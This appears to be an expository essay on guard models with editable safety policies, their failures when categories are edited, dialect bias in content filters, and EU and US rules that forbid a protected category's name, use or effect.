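Deleting a category from a guard model's prompt does not change what the model learned about it, a problem that word lists don't have. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) addressed this while training a Meta guard model of the same name. They started from a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on prompts and responses that specialists had sorted into "safe" and six forbidden categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

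Inan and colleagues wanted the model to judge each message only by the categories in its prompt, so they changed the training examples. In some, they removed a random number of categories that the message did not violate and kept the original answer. In others, they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the answer to "safe". A request for illegal drugs was therefore labelled "unsafe" when the prompt included the drugs category and "safe" when it did not. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not learn that a certain number always meant drugs.

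This training teaches the model that "unsafe" depends on the list of categories, which may conflict with the policy's own wording. The criminal planning category covers criminal activities that don't fit any other category. If an operator deletes the drugs category, a literal reading puts a request for help with selling drugs under criminal planning. In training, however, the same request got the answer "safe" once its own category was gone, even if criminal planning was still on the list. The size of the criminal planning category adds to the uncertainty, since it had 3,915 of the 13,997 training and test prompts, while the drugs category had 566. An operator who wants to allow conversations about drugs should also write an exception into the criminal planning category.

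Chakrabarti and colleagues took the idea further with CoPE, a guard model with 9 billion parameters. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote five versions of a policy, from permissive to strict. For some subjects they also made three to five variants of each version by deleting subcategories, for example by removing one group from those a hate-speech policy protects. The same post then appeared in the training data with opposite answers under different policies. A model that learned only what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these examples wrong.

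The evaluation of CoPE used posts and policy variants kept out of training. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the policy) with recall (the share of policy-breaking posts that the model flags). CoPE scored 91% on hate speech and 73% on harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI. On a public hate-speech collection, the two tied at 84%. The first two comparisons gave CoPE some advantage, because the test policies were variants of the training policies and the answers came from the same labelling process. The scores also pool all the variants, so they don't show how often posts about a group deleted from the policy passed.

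Since 2025 developers have released many guard models with editable policies. With *OpenGuardrails* (2025), each request can set which categories are active and how sensitive the filter is. *DynaGuard* (2025) accepts rules unrelated to harm, such as a requirement to mention a company's award when a customer asks about reliability. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lets operators widen, narrow or add categories at runtime. *SingGuard* (2026) offers similar choices, and its training data include examples whose answers change with the policy. The prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026) instructs the model to judge the input against each numbered policy independently. This should make the model less likely to rely on one overall judgement of harm, but content from a removed category will still be flagged if a neighbouring policy's wording covers it.

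### Tests with edited policies

An ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a guard model follows its policy, because most harmful content is harmful under any policy. A better test has the model judge the same item under two policies that require opposite answers. A model that ignores the policy will give the same answer both times, so it will never get both right. Its accuracy will still be 50%, which looks like a weak ability to follow the policy.

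*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from 265 images and 28 policies in seven categories. A policy for medical education might allow a picture of nudity that a family service would block. The paired score is the percentage of pairs, each with one image and two policies that require opposite verdicts, for which a model gets both verdicts right. The table gives averages over policies of a familiar type and policies held out of training.

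| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

An earlier version of Llama Guard learned to ignore missing categories, but Llama Guard 4 almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. Its low F1 suggests that it let most images through under any policy. GuardReasoner had a much better F1 because it flagged many more images, but it was hardly better at following the policy. The general models did better than the specialised ones, and people who took the same test were 89% accurate.

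Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs in which the same image appeared with a policy that blocked it and a policy that allowed it. The training penalised the model unless it gave the image a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy. Without this penalty, the larger version's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. The model's ability to apply a policy is still partly specific to the kinds it was trained on, as its accuracy was 86.3% on familiar policies and 69.9% on held-out ones.

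Text filters have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four language models three separate rules, which forbid strongly offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. A user who asks how to kill someone and escape punishment violates the rule on intent but not the one on instructions, since the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model tested, flagged the question under both. If an operator removed the rule on intent but kept the one on instructions, the filter would still block the question.

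On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the four models gave the right pair of answers in only 6% to 17% of the cases where the rules on intent and instructions disagreed. On three other collections, they did so in 22% to 53% of such cases. Flipping a coin for each answer would score 25%. The answers counted as correct came from a formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to another model's ratings of each text, so some of them are wrong. But in a check on 200 texts, chosen to include many of the disputed kind, the majority of five human judges agreed with the formula on 84% of texts for intent and 98% for instructions. Faulty labels therefore probably explain only part of the failure.

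The case closest to removing a category is a rule that explicitly permits something. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, in which anything not forbidden was allowed. The rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while the rules for live chat during video-game tournaments forbade only insults about gender. Of the texts GPT-4.1 flagged under the shopping rules, 72% broke those rules, compared with only 51% under the chat rules. Some of that drop would occur even in a model that adapted quite well, because the chat rules forbid fewer things and so leave more texts to flag by mistake. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised the average F1 by only 0.03 in a subset of six models.

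*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 2 billion parameters that checks the steps an AI agent proposes to take, such as reading a file. Like CLIP, the model compares its representation of a step with its representations of the category names, so an operator can edit the category list without adding rows to the output layer. Hu and colleagues changed the list for 24 steps while keeping the weights fixed.

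| Edit to the category list | Correct decisions out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Add a category | 24 |
| Rename a category | 20 |
| Split a category into narrower ones | 20 |
| Reverse the order of the list | 18 |
| Merge categories | 16 |
| Delete a category and name a fallback for its members | 12 |

Deleting a category caused the most errors, even though the list named its replacement. The number of correct decisions fell from 23 to 12 out of 24, which is too large a drop to blame on chance, although the sample and the model are small. Even reversing the order of the list, which changes no category's meaning, led to five fewer correct decisions. Splitting categories caused more worrying errors. The model misclassified all four steps that belonged in the new, narrower categories. In one of them, the agent read a file of passwords, which the original list classed as "Credential access".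 When the list had "Password file access" instead, the model classified this harmful step as "Benign workspace action".

Models are better at adopting a new policy than these results suggest, at least when the policy is unrelated to harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports replacing a safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, without retraining. The system, in which language models debate each case using passages from the policy, was right 90% of the time. The base model gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, so most of this ability came from general skill in reading and reasoning. Models had little reason to learn a conflicting definition of vandalism, which may be why the new policy worked so well.

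Applying many policies at once is harder. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model, released in two sizes in October 2025, that interprets a developer's own policy each time it runs. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version applied every supplied policy correctly on 46.3% of test items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. A model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right on only 48% of items. This strict measure is relevant to an operator who deletes one policy and wants the answers on all the others to stay right.

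According to the technical report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy-reading model. They are also faster, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content its internal version of that model should examine. In this setup, adding a category to the written policy may have little effect if the small classifier never learned to pass such content on. Removing a category is easier, because the policy-reading model can allow any content in that category that the small classifier still sends it.

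*Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on unchanged content, and proposes a filter that doesn't read a policy. The filter stores past cases with their labels and compares each new item with them. Every case that is similar enough votes according to its current label. To allow something, the operator has to find and relabel all the relevant cases, including those filed under neighbouring categories, but doesn't change the network that computes the representations.

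### Harmless text that resembles a banned category

A filter can also learn to flag features that no policy mentions. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias began with the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect.

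An invented example shows how such labels affect a filter. Suppose that annotators called 10% of the posts in mainstream English offensive and 20% of those in African American English, although the two groups were equally polite. A classifier trained on these labels learns to multiply the odds that a post is offensive by:

```
(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25
```

A filter with a threshold of 50% would pass a blunt but harmless post in mainstream English with odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. It would block the same post in African American English if the odds rose to 2.25 to 2, or 53%. The operator has no "dialect" category to remove, and removing "insults" or "threats" leaves the extra weight on dialect in every remaining category that learned it.

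Most guard models are built on language models, which have a related problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, from Hofmann and colleagues in 2024. When a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes. When the prompt contained only text in African American English, they judged the speaker negatively. The gap was larger in models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developers had trained them further on people's ratings of their answers. That training seems to have suppressed the stereotypes that raters could see but left the association with dialect intact, much as deleting an output label leaves the model's representation of the category unchanged.

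Researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models and other varieties of English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested models' judgments about housing with the matched-guise method, a sociolinguistic technique that compares reactions to speakers who differ only in how they talk. Across Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, the models' bias followed both racial identity and the prestige of the variety. An auditor who reads only a model's written output is unlikely to notice this bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found covert bias in both open-weight and closed models, and more of it when a model is given two dialects side by side. Both studies measure judgments and associations, and neither shows how often a working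 filter blocks a harmless post because of its dialect.

The bias can enter at several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the filters developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove African American English, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A filter against toxic text can leave the next model with few ordinary examples of the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often scored the mainstream version higher.

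Reclaimed slurs are harder for a written policy to handle, because the same word can be an attack from an outsider and a sign of belonging within the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) collected uses of three slurs that members of the affected communities had classified as reclaimed or derogatory. It tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that is being retired. Systems built for moderation handled reclaimed slurs about as well as the general models did. Only systems that took their policy from the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed their stated reasons more than their decisions. An operator who adds an exception for reclaimed slurs and then checks a few explanations may therefore believe the edit worked while the filter still blocks the same posts.

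## Rules that forbid a name, a use or an effect

There are three common ways to word a rule that restricts a classifier, whether the rule is in an operator's moderation policy or in a law. Under a name rule, the system may not receive the category as an input or output it as a label. Under a use rule, it may not rely on the category or on any stand-in for it. Under an effect rule, its results may not differ by category, whatever causes the difference.

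### One insurer under three rules

The example of the invented insurer from the discussion of proxies shows how much these wordings differ. In that example, living in the district adds $200 to a customer's expected claims, and belonging to the group adds $1,000.

| Rule | Price in the district | Price elsewhere | Average gap between members and non-members | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 for members, $200 for others | $1,000 for members, $0 for others | $1,100 | $0 |
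| Name | $950 | $250 | $350 | $433 |
| Use | $700 | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| Effect | $600 | $600 | $0 | $557 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's price and expected claims. When the insurer has only the address, it loses the least accuracy under the name rule, because it can still fit the best possible prices to the address. Under the use rule, the address may affect the price only by its own $200. Under the effect rule, the address may not affect the price at all, because any price difference between the districts would create a gap between the groups.

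The insurer needs data on group membership to follow the use rule, because a model trained on the address alone gives the address a weight of $700. The insurer has to train on both address and membership, which gives the address a weight of $200, and then price every customer as if they were half a member. Tschantz mentions methods of this kind, in which the training algorithm takes the protected attribute as input but the finished model does not.

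Rules can also conflict. The insurer could meet the effect rule with a slightly smaller error ($550) by charging non-members $100 more than members at the same address, but that would break the name rule.

### Data that reveal the name

An auditor can check a rule that forbids a name by comparing the system's inputs and labels with a list of forbidden ones, without data about any person. A system that recovers the category from proxies doesn't break such a rule. For example, Facebook's Special Ad Audiences complied with the 2019 settlement but still turned a list of women into an audience that was 91% female.

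The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets strict conditions on processing data that reveal sensitive traits, including ethnic origin, religion, political views, health and sexual orientation. In 2022, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether these conditions also apply to data that only imply a trait. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people in public service to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The declarations named each person's spouse or partner, so readers could usually work out that person's sexual orientation.

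The Court disagreed with its Advocate General and held that such a name is sensitive data because it can reveal sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Publication of public sector workers' sensitive data*. It also held that Lithuania could have met its aims by showing the information to fewer people. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* describes the ruling as covering any personal data that could indirectly reveal a listed trait.

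This stops a company from escaping the law by deleting a column and keeping an obvious substitute. But the auditor now has to judge what someone could deduce from the data, and almost every feature reveals a little. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features only weakly associated with the trait. In the Lithuanian case the deduction was close to certain. An interest in Ted Nugent, by contrast, raises the chance that an American is a Republican from 50% to about 70%, and the judges did not have to decide whether a clue of that strength counts. If every such clue counts, ordinary shopping records become sensitive data, and many lawful uses of them become much harder.

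A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 GDPR reform would have limited the law's list of sensitive data to data that reveal a trait directly, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal, and Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved" (Newman 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

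### Advertising and the limits of "profiling"

The Digital Services Act's ban on ads based on sensitive profiling is a use rule, so an auditor has to establish that a platform's system neither uses the GDPR's sensitive categories directly nor infers them from combinations of harmless data. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, the accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok on this point by testing whether its moderation system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. This test checks a name rule and can't detect an audience that the platform has assembled from users' behaviour.

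Auditors can't rely on the explanations that platforms attach to ads either. Zard and colleagues tested YouTube with user profiles that had opted out of personalised ads. The explanations mentioned only age and general location, but the researchers found that the users' search terms had triggered the ads.

The rule also covers only paid ads and only profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that an ad for weight-loss pills beside an article about eating disorders falls outside it, because the advertiser chose the page rather than the reader. Zard and colleagues want to close this gap by extending the definition to any process that aims to estimate or approximate a user's association with an attribute, including through the content they are viewing. That would cover the health-supplement ads on videos about depression, and probably also a publisher of prayer books that advertises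 on a Christian channel, which few people would call abuse.

Regulators have given little guidance on how they would prove a breach. When Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms' addictive design breaches DSA* was published, the Commission had issued one non-compliance decision under the Act, fining X €120 million over deceptive design, its ad archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not address the use of sensitive data in ads, which civil-society groups had complained about.

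### What falls outside a named category in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of classifier based on their purpose. The first sorts individuals using biometric data, such as their face, voice or gait, to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The second infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

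| Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring race from a voice | Sorting people by skin or eye colour |
| Inferring religion from a face or tattoos | Sorting people by headscarves, crosses or other clothing |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from how they type | Inferring emotions from the text itself |
| Tracking the anger of call-centre staff | Tracking the anger of their customers |
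| Concluding that an employee is unhappy with customers | Counting how often a newsreader smiles at the camera |
| Tracking students' eyes in an online exam to detect anxiety | Tracking their eyes to detect cheating |
| Detecting burnout among staff | Detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers |

A company can't avoid the ban just by changing the label, because the Commission counts a system that detects an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition. Counting smiles is also banned if the employer uses the count to infer how employees feel. In that case and in the exam example, a permitted system and a banned one may use the same camera and measurements, so an auditor has to find out what the operator infers from them.

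The Commission places systems that output skin colour outside the ban, although they give their users most of what a race label would. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the same difficulty with systems that avoid explicit inference but still enable similar outcomes. The Commission is stricter about the related ban on building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping. That ban still covers a company that scrapes one group of people at a time if the end result is functionally the same. The Commission's examples of biometric categorisation include no equally broad rule.

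The ban on emotion recognition rules out some uses that employees might welcome. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer may not use a system to detect depression or burnout. A system outside both bans may still count as high-risk under the Act or break data protection law. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

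A newer ban deals more directly with the difference between a label and a capability, though it concerns systems that generate content. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to sell a system made for this purpose. It also forbids them to sell a system that lacks adequate safeguards if its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without "significant technical modification".

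The legislators explicitly left companies free to develop the underlying capability. Their test is how much work a user must do to get the forbidden result. This is similar to the distinction between a capability that is usable at once and one that needs new training. An auditor has to try to produce the material, including by using known ways around the safeguards. A filter that blocks the word "nude" but lets a description through would probably fail.

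### Rules about results

In American law, a practice has a "disparate impact" if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In an employment case, the plaintiff shows that a practice, such as a screening model, rejects one group more often. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The law therefore permits some unequal results. If the same test applied to the insurer, the insurer might defend the $100 gap that remains under the use rule, but it would struggle to defend the other $250.

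Inferring a category from proxies doesn't help a company evade a rule that forbids an effect, because an auditor compares outcomes and needn't know which column produced them. An auditor can likewise test a content filter by measuring how often it blocks harmless posts in each dialect, without looking for a dialect feature inside the model.

Federal enforcement of these rules has shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026.

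Workers and tenants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. For federally funded programmes, a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already ended private lawsuits over disparate impact, which left enforcement to the agencies.

Regulation of Facebook's housing ads has shifted from inputs towards effects. According to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), the Fair Housing Act has served both to keep age, race and gender out of ad targeting and to force changes to the targeting algorithm. The 2019 settlement mostly removed inputs. Under a June 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta retired Special Ad Audiences and built a system to control who actually sees a housing ad.

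For each ad, the system compares the people eligible to see it with those who saw it. Targets set in January 2023 required the difference by sex to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity to be no more than 10% for 81.0%. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the agreement was due to run until 27 June 2026. In the earlier test, 66% of the people who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men, although the audience was expected to be balanced. By the same measure, that would be a difference of 16 points.

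The measure does not capture any skew in the eligible audience. If an advertiser could choose an audience that was 90% white, and Meta delivered the ad to the same mix, the difference would be zero. The limits on what advertisers may select therefore still matter.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* found that the system reduced the differences but also raised the price of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The paper also criticises the settlement for counting how often an ad appears instead of how many people see it, and for allowing Meta to meet the target by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more. If an ad would have reached 600 women and 400 men from a balanced audience, showing it to 400 of each meets the target without reaching any more men.

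### Measuring a category that the system may not use

An auditor needs no personal data to check a rule that forbids a name, but usually needs to know the protected attribute of at least a sample of people to test for proxies or unequal results.

An auditor needs a smaller sample to detect a larger difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 people from each group. If the rates are 50% and 48%, the auditor needs about 9,800 from each.

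A company without such data can estimate the attribute, as Meta does for race, using people's surnames and where they live. The auditor is then using proxies to look for the effects of proxies. Errors in the estimates hide part of the difference. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the estimate is right for 80% of each, with mistakes unrelated to the outcome:

```
measured gap = true gap × (2 × 0.80 − 1) = true gap × 0.6
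```

A true gap of 16 points would appear as 9.6 and pass a limit of 10.

The GDPR makes it difficult to collect the real data on ethnicity, religion and health, because it classes them as sensitive. It does not class sex and age as sensitive, so checking for gender proxies is legally simpler. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026 this permission has extended to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity".

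To use the permission in the new Article 4a, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data, control who sees them and record why it needed them. It may not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect the people in the data but make outside checks harder. On a literal reading, a company can't give the data to an independent auditor, so the auditor would have to rely on tests that the company runs. After deleting the data, the company may have to collect them again to test the next version of its model. The article creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty, but legislators postponed it to December 2027 for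 some systems and August 2028 for others. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how providers should look for bias.

The ban on biometric categorisation makes it illegal to sell a system that infers ethnicity from faces. But a similar exception lets a developer label lawfully acquired face images by ethnicity to check that each group is fairly represented.

### The case for banning the name

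Rules that forbid a name are the easiest to evade, but they take little work to follow, and outsiders can often check compliance, as The Markup did when it looked up which advertising interests Facebook still offered. A company can also know in advance whether it complies, which is much harder if the rule depends on what someone might deduce or on results the company sees only after launch.

Some harms come from the name itself, as with Google's gorilla label. Similarly, a menu that lets a landlord exclude an ethnic group invites open discrimination. Removing the option stops landlords who would use it casually. A determined landlord can still combine other interests as a substitute, but doing so leaves evidence of intent.

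A rule that forbids a name does the most damage when it covers the records as well as the model. A bank that deletes ethnicity from its lending model can still test the model's decisions if it holds that information separately. If the rule also forbids the bank to hold it, neither the bank nor a regulator can measure how much ethnicity information the model can recover from the remaining columns. The rule should therefore specify which system may not receive the category, and allow a separate, restricted copy for testing.
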